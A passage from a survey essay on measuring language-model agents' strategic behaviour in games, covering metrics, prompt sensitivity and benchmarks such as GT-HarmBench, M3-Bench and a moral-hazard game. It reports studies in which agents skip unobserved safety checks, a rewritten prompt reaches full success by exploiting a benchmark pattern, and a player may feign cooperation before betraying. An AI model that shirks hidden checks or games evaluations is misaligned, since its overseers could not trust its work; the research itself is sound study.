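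Frequencies leave out the order of moves. In matching pennies, a player who strictly alternates heads and tails plays each at exactly its equilibrium frequency, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found games with a Nash distance of 0 in which one player won every time. Nash distance also uses the equilibria of a single round. When a repeated game has no known end, two grim-trigger players who always cooperate can be in equilibrium and still get the worst possible Nash distance.

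Exploitability measures what a player could gain by switching to a better reply. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, use it for zero-sum games. If A is the table of Ann's payoffs, and p and q are the probabilities with which Ann and Ben choose their options, the exploitability of the pair is

maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ.

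Exploitability is the most Ann could earn against Ben's strategy minus the least Ben could hold her to, given her own strategy. If Ann always shows heads in matching pennies and Ben mixes evenly, exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. It is 0 only at an equilibrium. Calculating it requires finding each player's best reply, which is easy in a small payoff table and usually impossible in a long negotiation.

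Total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, does not show how the payoffs are divided. A prisoner's dilemma round with payoffs of 5 and 0 scores higher than one with payoffs of 1 and 1, so a model can raise the total by letting others exploit it. Similarity to human play is usually measured by comparing averages, which can hide differences between players. A group in which half the members always cooperate and half never do has the same average cooperation rate as a group whose members all cooperate half the time.

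### Three players against tit-for-tat

Suppose three models each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, GTBench's standard opponent for this game, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Own points | Opponent's points | Total | NRA | Nash distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Defects only in round 10 | 32 | 27 | 59 | 0.08 | 1.90 |
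| Always defects | 14 | 9 | 23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The model that always defects earns the fewest points and has the lowest combined total, but it ranks first on NRA and on closeness to equilibrium. A company that chose its agent by NRA would therefore pick the one that earned the fewest points. No strategy gets a higher NRA against tit-for-tat than always defecting. A player can never finish more than 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat, so once it has that lead, its NRA rises as the combined total falls.

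### How many games a comparison needs

Language models and their opponents don't always make the same choice twice, so results vary from run to run. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open models play one another in five games, with 300 runs per pairing. They could detect more of the differences between models as they added runs, until the share levelled off at about 150. A rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points after 150 independent games, 18 after 30 and 44 after five. Many of the studies described so far ran closer to five games than to 150, including Welfare Diplomacy, which ran five per condition.

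The best model changed from game to game, so more runs would not produce one overall ranking. Llama 3.3 70B did best in a game where two firms decide how much to produce, but came second to last in Chicken. Granite 4.1 3B, a far smaller model, won at Chicken and in a sealed-bid auction. Even models from the same family played differently. Granite 8B drove straight in 96% of its Chicken games, whereas the 3B and 30B versions never did.

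In Colonel Blotto, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. Mammadli and colleagues explain that players close to equilibrium break even with each other in a zero-sum game, so their scores don't show who is better. But the scores don't prove that these models were close to equilibrium, since equally weak players would also break even.

### Wording, order and language

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested the effect of a game's setting separately from that of its payoffs. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games in five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two CEOs and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times. They calculated how much knowing the game or the setting helped to predict a model's choices. On average, the game mattered about three times as much as the setting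 for GPT-4 and slightly more than the setting for Llama 2. For GPT-3.5, the setting mattered about three times as much as the game, although neither explained much of the model's behaviour.

Even GPT-4 cooperated in every game when the prompt described the players as friends. It gave the long-term relationship as a reason, although the description of the game contradicted this.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, studied how assigned roles affect agents' choices. Four agents (an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen) each chose between two actions in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. In 12 of these, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the others to let it happen. When the prompt described each agent's identity and motives, all four small models almost never reached this equilibrium, even when given the full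 payoff table. With the payoff table but no descriptions, Qwen's 7B model reached it in 65% of runs and its 32B model in 90%, while Llama and Mistral never did.

The 90-point swing overstates the effect on individual choices, because the group reached the equilibrium only if all four agents chose the equilibrium action. If each had chosen it half the time, independently of the others, the group would have reached the equilibrium in only 6% of runs. Results from the other 41 scenarios also cast doubt on whether Qwen was simply following the payoffs once the role descriptions were removed. In those scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium, so agents that followed the payoffs should have done well. But showing the payoffs to agents without role descriptions cut the 32B model's success from 96.1% to 16.6%.

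Changing only the layout of a prompt can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a paragraph, a bullet list or a table to tell models that they were strategic and wanted to maximize their payoff. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats, with 30 runs each. The same change moved another leading model's rate by only 1 point. Testing a single format can't show how sensitive a model is to layout. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend more robustness checks for stronger claims, and the most for policy advice.

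The words used to label the options also affect what models choose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt asked only for an action, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The models kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but no longer did so consistently when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". This supports the practice, common since Akata and colleagues' study, of giving the options neutral labels such as F and J.

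The evidence that the order of options affects play is less direct. In the same study, pairs that coordinated in the Battle of the Sexes nearly always settled on player A's favourite, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos name the order of the options as a possible cause. Affonso shuffled the options, which guards against this problem. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as strongly as the choice of model, so results from English prompts may not hold for the same agent in another language.

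### Famous games

A model may know the answer to a famous game without being able to work it out. Nie and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that solved textbook games perfectly. They then gave it zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names, 50 of each size, and counted the best of four attempts at each. It came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the result for two-option games to 10%.

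Some of this gap is due to difficulty rather than memory. About a third of random two-by-two zero-sum games have no equilibrium unless players randomize, and the share grows quickly with the size of the table. Most of the famous dilemmas have an equilibrium that doesn't require randomizing. But difficulty can't explain all of the gap, because a simple rule, picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, solved 72% of the two-by-two games. These results also come from a small model, and a strong reasoning model might calculate the answer.

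*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses four classic games and 11 random ones, argues the opposite, that classic games leak nothing because each is a class of games rather than a specific payoff table. This is unconvincing because defecting is the dominant choice in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs, so a model that recognizes the class already has the answer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros have better reasons for thinking that the models in their tournaments were reasoning. The models faced situations that could not have occurred in earlier tournaments, especially when they played other language models. They developed different styles, although they had presumably learned from the same literature. They also tracked what opponents did in their written explanations. The differences in style are weak evidence, because companies train their models differently. The new situations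 are stronger evidence, though a strategy learned from a book can also work against a new opponent.

### Replaced models and unfamiliar partners

Results can go out of date even when the experiment was sound. In Affonso's data, cooperation falls from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, so a company that replaced the first model with the second would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly says the new model would defect 33 times more often, a figure that is actually the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The company would not see the change in ordinary capability benchmarks, which don't measure cooperation.

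Many studies let a model play only against copies of itself, which is convenient but can make the model look better or worse than it is. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies tend to make the same choice. This helps in a stag hunt, where the players need to match, but hurts in games where they need to do different things, because the copies have no way to settle which of them should give way. Two different models might do better in those games.

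When interests partly conflict, how much a model cooperates can depend on its partner. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the three larger models cooperated perfectly with their own copies, but their cooperation collapsed when they played against Llama-3-8B, which defected in almost every round.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder effect in Hanabi, where all players share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini 11.3, while mixed teams scored in between in early results. Self-play may be a fair guide to performance with other partners when all players share a goal, but the model Liao and colleagues trained did worse with people than with its copy even in a fully cooperative game.

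### Is cooperation a lack of skill?

A model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's outcome, or because it is bad at pursuing its own goal. A poor strategist may fail to work out that exploiting the other player would benefit it, or may choose "cooperate" because it sounds like the right thing to do. Its cooperation would then be falsely reassuring, since it could disappear as models improve.

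If this is right, we won't learn much from another prisoner's dilemma experiment. It would be more useful to test separately whether an agent can find an equilibrium, gives up something to help others, keeps promises even when breaking them would leave it better off, and resists exploitation. Researchers could then study how each of these properties affects what happens when agents meet.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave four models 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an exact equilibrium in 42% of them, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. In the named prisoner's dilemma, asking for step-by-step reasoning took Llama-3-70B from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round, and moved both Qwen models most of the way to defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the cooperation to a habit triggered by words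 rather than a lack of competence, but the results from the random games suggest that the models had both problems.

The argument that most cooperation reflects a lack of skill is weaker for recent models. It implies that the most cooperative models should be the weakest strategists, but in Affonso's comparison the most cooperative model was one of the strongest he tested. Scores for strategic depth also varied far less than cooperation did, with a standard deviation of 11% of the mean. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round, so it could evidently identify the reason to defect, and many of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated only once a contract made it worthwhile.

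A lack of skill can also look like selfishness. In Lorè and Heydari's Prisoner's Delight game, cooperating is better for a player whatever the other does. GPT-3.5 still defected often, which is a mistake even for a completely selfish player. Any study that interprets defection as greed could easily check that interpretation by including such a game.

A newer model has sometimes shown restraint to the point of bankruptcy. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had groups of four agents draw on a shared stock for eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 per period, so it had to withdraw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 13.4, and 13 of its 60 agents went bankrupt. The agents had reason to think that restraint would protect the stock, but they apparently failed to check whether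 they were withdrawing enough to avoid bankruptcy.

Reading a model's reasoning can help distinguish these explanations. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses another language model to label each piece of reasoning with any of 17 justifications, such as maximizing one's own payoff or expecting the other player to choose alike. But a written justification may not be what produced the choice, so it is more reliable to change the payoffs and see whether the model changes its move. On the present evidence, lack of skill explains much of the cooperation by older and smaller models, but not the differences among the leading ones.

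### Predicting behaviour from a few games

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so it would be useful to predict its behaviour from a small sample. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tried this with seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. They predicted behaviour in new scenarios using five to ten calibration scenarios, with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70.

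R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, with 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect prediction. At an R² of 0.51, the typical error is about 30% smaller than from guessing the average. For example, if a model's cooperation rate typically differs from its average by 30 points across scenarios, the prediction would typically be off by 21 points. That accuracy is good enough to decide which agents need closer testing, but not to promise a client how an agent will behave.

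In the same study, model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational. Each model therefore has to be calibrated separately, and probably again after every update. Prompt layout also matters, at least for models like GPT-5.2, so the calibration prompts should resemble the ones the agent will get in use.

### Playing like a person and playing well

Making the same mistakes as people counts as success for a model meant to simulate them, but as failure for an agent working for a user.

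In Gao and Raffo's study, Qwen always cooperated and earned 300 points over 100 rounds with a fixed partner, while people averaged 212. It imitated the human players poorly, and it outscored them only because its partner was a copy that also always cooperated. The prompt mixed the goals of imitating people and scoring well. It described the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, then instructed it to choose only to maximize its total points.

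*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites work in which leading models guess around 18 in guessing games, while people typically guess 37. If the target is two thirds of the average, 18 is too low to win against people, but it is closer to the winning number than 37 is. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore play this game worse than the leading models do.

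Surveys often treat different standards as one. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* does this when it compares payoff tables with Werewolf, and Feng and colleagues do it when they use a single pass mark. A model can improve on one standard while getting worse on another, so an overall trend in "performance" has no clear meaning.

Downes and colleagues argue that the two goals may need different training. A language model has nothing at stake, although it learns to predict text about people who do. They expect better reasoning to make a model act more in line with the incentives stated in the prompt, but not to give it interests of its own or make a group of its copies as varied as a group of people.

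To test this, they asked 540 agents from three model families how much they would withdraw from the shared stock at each level of withdrawals by others. Between 92% and 100% of the agents in each family adjusted their withdrawals to everyone else's, and none was a free rider. About 30% of people in similar experiments are free riders, but that figure comes from a different game. The simulated stock also could never run out, and one agent's withdrawals had no effect on the others, so there was nothing to free-ride on. A fair test for free riders needs a stock that the agents can exhaust.

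## The claim that general-sum interactions are under-studied

Researchers who build new tests for language models often justify them by pointing to a gap in earlier work. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write that current benchmarks mostly use either fixed partners or fully competitive games, and so miss the situations where cooperation and self-interest both matter. Complaints like this rest on an argument with three premises:

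1. Most dealings that deployed agents will have are general-sum.
2. The studies in the surveys concentrate on zero-sum games, teams with a shared goal and a few tiny dilemmas.
3. Behaviour in those settings doesn't predict behaviour elsewhere.

If all three claims are true, we can learn little from the surveyed evidence about the interactions that matter. But each claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

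### Are most real dealings general-sum?

The usual support for this premise comes from Dafoe and colleagues, who counted 144 simple games and found that nearly all contain some common interest. They add that a game of pure conflict can stop being one if one player can pay the other. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the same delivery slot, which is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and each has an equal chance of getting it. On average, Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 0.5. If Ann can pay Ben 2 to step aside, both do better, with Ann getting 8 and Ben getting 2.

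But the list of 144 games includes each type once, however often it comes up, so it doesn't show how common each type is in practice. If a company's agents placed a million zero-sum bets a day and negotiated one contract, almost all of their interactions would be zero-sum, even though general-sum games dominate the list. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but they don't count real cases.

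Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting situations in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They took 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, and had GPT-5.1 decide which of six well-known games fitted each one. GPT-5.1 found real strategic interaction between several parties in 604 entries, or 37.5%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because none of the six games is zero-sum. The researchers used only games that look the same from both players' positions, which rules out matching pennies, for example.

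Another objection is that many agent teams today work for a single principal (the person or company an agent acts for). In the software teams that Hao and colleagues describe, for example, no agent is supposed to have interests of its own. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a person and their agent "vertical", and coordination among several principals whose wishes all count "horizontal". Much of the interaction between agents today may be common-interest, at least by design.

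Agents with the same owner can still have different incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) points out that checking a claim or flagging a risk takes an agent time and computing power, while the benefit often goes to another agent. If a company tells each agent to finish its own job quickly and cheaply, each has a reason to skip this work, and the company has unintentionally created a general-sum game.

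Nobody has shown that most interactions will be general-sum. A safer claim is that many will be, especially when agents buy, sell or negotiate for different people, and the rest of the argument depends only on this weaker claim.

### What the surveyed studies cover

The earliest numbers on the neglect of general-sum interactions date from 2020, before the current wave of language models. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort research on interacting agents by whether their interests conflicted. They then looked at which of these studies other papers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10% to 15% of these citations were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

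This shows that machine learning leaned more towards conflict than neighbouring fields did, but not that most of the research was about conflict, since at least 85% of the citations went elsewhere. Citations also measure attention rather than the number of studies, and one famous chess program can attract many citations.

The table below classifies by payoffs the scenarios in Zhang and colleagues' survey of strategic reasoning and the benchmarks in Hao and colleagues' survey of multi-agent systems. The classification is new, as neither survey counts its studies this way. Each study is classified by the players' payoffs in its main game, or in most of its games if it has several. Contests between two teams count as zero-sum, and so does standard Diplomacy, because its total payoff is fixed. The last row is for studies in which nobody else's choices affect the model's payoff, or whose payoffs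 are unclear or too mixed to classify. MAgIC, which Zhang and colleagues list twice, counts once.

| Payoffs | Zhang and colleagues' scenarios | Hao and colleagues' benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 18 | 0 |
| Common-interest | 3 | 6 |
| General-sum | 25 | 0 |
| No other player, or unclear | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 15 |

General-sum studies are the largest group in Zhang and colleagues' list. Others might classify a few differently. For example, two studies of simulated wars and one of social role-play have no explicit payoffs, but general-sum would still lead by 22 to 18 without those three. The zero-sum studies are mostly of chess, poker, Werewolf and Avalon. The last row includes predicting share prices and playing the shooting game Doom.

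Hao and colleagues' table is very different, largely because their scope is much broader. None of its 15 benchmarks is mainly general-sum, and most give one agent or one team a task, such as fixing software or planning a trip. MultiAgentBench comes closest to an exception, since it tests competition as well as collaboration.

General-sum games therefore look neglected when compared with all research on groups of agents, of which they are a small part. But by April 2024 they already made up a large part of the research on strategic behaviour, and the many later studies of dilemmas and bargaining have probably increased that share.

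### Many studies of a few situations

An obvious objection to the claim of neglect is that the prisoner's dilemma gets, if anything, too much attention. Of the 25 general-sum studies in Zhang and colleagues' list, at least six use it and another four have models haggle over a price, so two situations account for at least ten of the studies.

This reply is right about the number of studies but doesn't cover their variety. In a typical prisoner's dilemma experiment, two players who know all the payoffs play one or a few rounds with nothing real at stake, and they are often copies of the same model. Repeating the experiment with more models would still test only one kind of situation.

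When a company's agent looks for a supplier, several suppliers compete, the relationship may last for years, each side hides its costs, real money is involved, and every agent may run on a different model. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same model differs in the number of players, the time horizon, private information, the stakes and the similarity of the agents. If each of these features had only two settings, there would be 32 combinations, and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between copies is one of them.

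Other studies change some of these features, but few change most of them together. Abdelnabi's construction negotiation has six parties with secret scores, and the trade simulation TradeWar runs for five years. The second premise is therefore much stronger if it means that research on general-sum interactions is narrow than if it means that researchers have neglected them.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

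Narrow evidence would be enough if behaviour carried over from one situation to another. Smith and colleagues ran a contest to test this at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. The contest used Concordia, a program in which a language model acts as game master, describing events and deciding the outcome of what characters try to do.

The contest had five settings:

- **Reality show.** Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt.
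- **Pub coordination.** Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling.** Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- **Labour action.** Workers choose each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but a striker loses that day's pay.
- **State formation.** Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and each elder has to keep their own village satisfied.

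Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that a team could win only through the program it wrote around the model. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organizers ranked the agents on 14 hidden ones with new times, places and characters. In some of these, most of the characters were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether it would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent was a newcomer among characters with their own habits, such as stubbornness or unconditional generosity.

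The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst score theoretically possible in each scenario (0) to the best (1). The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and far lower in several others. Only five agents clearly beat the organizers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

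Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. If so, even small changes of story and partner could make a successful strategy fail. But Smith and colleagues don't report the size of the drop, and a small 2024 model may have lost track of what it was doing, which they say sometimes happened. They also give no human scores, so 0.426 is hard to judge, and they didn't compare an agent's play in a simple dilemma with its play in the richer settings. The contest supports the third premise, but not very strongly.

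### Writing realistic scenarios by the hundred

A better test would put the same models into many situations whose payoffs are known. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to produce such situations in bulk. Chan, Riché and Clifton asked paid writers and a version of GPT-3 to write everyday stories with the structure of a particular game. For a prisoner's dilemma, the writer had to explain separately why the story had each of the game's defining features.

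Writing scenarios that matched the intended game turned out to be hard. Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of 80 prisoner's dilemmas by human writers, often because the story really described Chicken or a stag hunt, and many of the others needed heavy editing. Paid reviewers rejected 264 of the 400 that GPT-3 wrote. When Chan and colleagues rechecked 20 of the reviewed prisoner's dilemmas, they estimated the reviewers' false positive rate at 85%. The final set has 786 scenarios, which also include sharing games and decisions about punishment.

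The larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions chose the cooperative option more often than the smaller ones. They made the same choices whether the story described a single meeting or an endless series, although that difference should matter in a prisoner's dilemma. The models seem to have responded to the story's tone rather than its incentives.

Three years later, Cobben and colleagues could use a model for nearly all of this work. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks, which fitted about three games each, giving 1,816 risk-game pairs. It wrote a story for each pair, with payoffs between −10 and 10, and then graded the stories for realism and correct structure. The 1,535 that passed make up the current version of GT-HarmBench (an earlier version had 2,009).

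In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. If both accept, they keep rough parity. If only one does, the other gains a decisive advantage, and if neither does, they enter a dangerous arms race. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

The same model wrote and graded the stories, which is a weakness, but other checks came out well. The payoffs have the right order in 99.7% of the scenarios. Two people sorted 30 of the stories into the six games without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed on 26.

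### One game as a guide to another

Fifteen models played GT-HarmBench against copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an outcome with the highest total payoff.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 70 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 84 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 81 |
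| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 57 | 85 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 50 | 26 | 85 |
| *Average of all 15* | 47 | 77 | 47 | 57 | 80 |

Overall, the models reached the best total 61% of the time. That figure depends on the mix of games, since nearly a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas. If all six games had equal weight, including an easy one in which the players' interests coincide, it would be 68%. In Battle of the Sexes, the average model did no better than chance, since two players who flipped coins would meet half the time.

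In the full results for all 15 models, a model's score in the prisoner's dilemma has a correlation of about 0.54 with its score in the stag hunt, 0.49 with Chicken, and only 0.15 with Battle of the Sexes. Prisoner's dilemma scores therefore account for about 29%, 24% and 2% of the variance between models in those games. These estimates are rough because there are only 15 models, but prisoner's dilemma scores seem to partly predict behavior in other games where trust or restraint matters, and to predict very little about how models settle a disagreement over where to meet.

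The story around the payoffs matters even more. Both players cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas that came with stories. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models reached mutual defection 91% of the time on average. Testing only bare payoff tables would have badly underestimated how often the same models cooperate when given a story about weapons or elections.

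The researchers also added text to the scenarios that described an institution, such as a contract or a chance to exchange messages before playing. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Contracts, which did best in CoopEval, raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because each model learned that the other driver would swerve and often went straight as a result.

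GT-HarmBench adds realistic stakes, which earlier tests mostly lacked. Cobben and colleagues compare its 1,535 "instances" with 10 in GTBench and 4 in CoopEval, but the 1,535 are different stories built on six types of game. The older study by Akata and colleagues, which they credit with 144 instances, covers many more types. Every GT-HarmBench scenario has two players who choose once and know all the consequences. The main results come from models playing copies of themselves, and scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other.

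### Longer games and larger groups

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the structure of the game instead of the story. Its 24 games fall into four levels: one-off games between two players, repeated games, group dilemmas, and games with private information or hidden roles. Eleven models played against each other and against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, with and without a chance to talk. Fifty people also played all 24 games.

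M3-Bench scores each player's actions, stated reasons and messages separately, to catch a player who cooperates for several rounds while planning to betray the other. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges the reasons. The table shows average scores out of 100 at the hardest level.

| | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
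| GPT-5 pro | 82 | 92 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78 | 94 | 58 |
| People | 81 | 78 | 85 |

The two models built for long reasoning, GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek's Speciale, explained themselves best but communicated worst, which Xie and colleagues describe as overthinking and undercommunicating. This would matter a great deal in a negotiation, where even a good plan depends on making the other side a convincing offer. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a contestant and a judge, but the researchers report that their conclusions held with other judges, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

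They also conclude that people were much more consistent than the models across the three scores, especially at the hardest level. The published numbers don't show this clearly. The paper gives separate results for three of the games at that level, and in those games people's highest and lowest scores differ by about 7 points on average, the same gap as for Claude Opus 4.5.

M3-Bench calls all 24 of its games mixed-motive, but one of the hardest, Kuhn poker, is zero-sum. A study of how models handle partly shared interests should exclude that game. Otherwise, the benchmark covers much of the missing variety, with groups, repeated play, private information and different kinds of opponents. It lacks realism because most of its games are classics with well-known answers.

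### Effort that nobody sees

In most of the games so far, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player eventually sees what the other did. In real work, effort is often invisible. Economists call it moral hazard when someone can skimp on effort because others can't observe it and bear much of the resulting loss.

Malenfant turned this into a game for two agents. Each has to choose one of several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and to do so it has to pay for the information and give up a small task with a reward of 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. A correct final choice earns an agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

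If both agents help, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − k = 0.65 − k, where k is the cost of the information. If neither helps, each gets about 0.35 from the small task, so helping is better for the pair when k is below 0.30. But an agent that keeps its small task while its partner helps gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, which is more than 0.65 − k when k is above 0.15. The game is therefore a social dilemma when k is between 0.15 and 0.30.

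In a simplified version, a scripted partner always did its part, and Malenfant varied how much of the team's reward went to the model. The total value of success was 1, so helping benefited the model only if its share was above 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so meant a net loss for itself, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

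In the full game, the two models nearly swapped behavior. Sol still helped 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70% of the time at 0.30, well beyond the point where a selfish player with an equal share would stop. Fable helped 56% of the time when the information was free and 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. The simplified choice therefore predicted behavior in the full game poorly, even though the incentives were much the same. This is some of the strongest evidence available for the third premise, although it comes from a few models in one artificial setting.

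Malenfant also shows that agents can achieve a high success rate without cooperating. An automatic method for rewriting prompts raised the success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for information fell from 51% to almost zero. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

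Unlike the other benchmarks, the experiment includes hidden effort. It is also relevant to teams of agents with a single owner, where a manager who looks only at results might never notice that the agents had stopped checking each other's work.

### What remains untested

The new tests fill different parts of the gap.

| | Players | Rounds | Private information | Setting | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
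| Concordia contest | Two or more | Usually several | Some | Everyday stories | Unfamiliar characters |
| GT-HarmBench | 2 | 1 | None | High-stakes stories | Mostly copies |
| M3-Bench | 2 or a group | 1 or several | In the hardest games | Mostly classic games | Other models, fixed rules |
| Moral hazard game | 2, up to 10 in some tests | 1, in stages | Hidden hazards and effort | Artificial safety check | Copies or a scripted partner |

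None of them combines high stakes with a long relationship, private information and partners built by other companies, all of which the agent looking for a supplier would face. The combination may matter more than the separate parts. For instance, stronger negotiators take more from weaker partners, but a weaker partner might respond differently if it could leave after the first bad deal.

The third premise also needs qualifying, because behaviour does carry over to some extent. The correlations in GT-HarmBench show this, and Cuhel, Za and Panos could predict about half of the variation in new scenarios from a handful of calibration games. The surveyed evidence is therefore of some use for other situations, especially those that resemble the tested ones in both payoffs and presentation. Nobody has yet worked out how quickly it becomes less useful as the resemblance decreases.

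The first premise would be the easiest to check, because companies that run agents keep records of their actions. Someone could draw a random sample of the agents' dealings with other parties, estimate what each side stood to gain or lose, and count how many were zero-sum, common-interest or in between. None of the surveys or benchmarks reports such a count, so researchers are choosing games without knowing which kinds agents play most.
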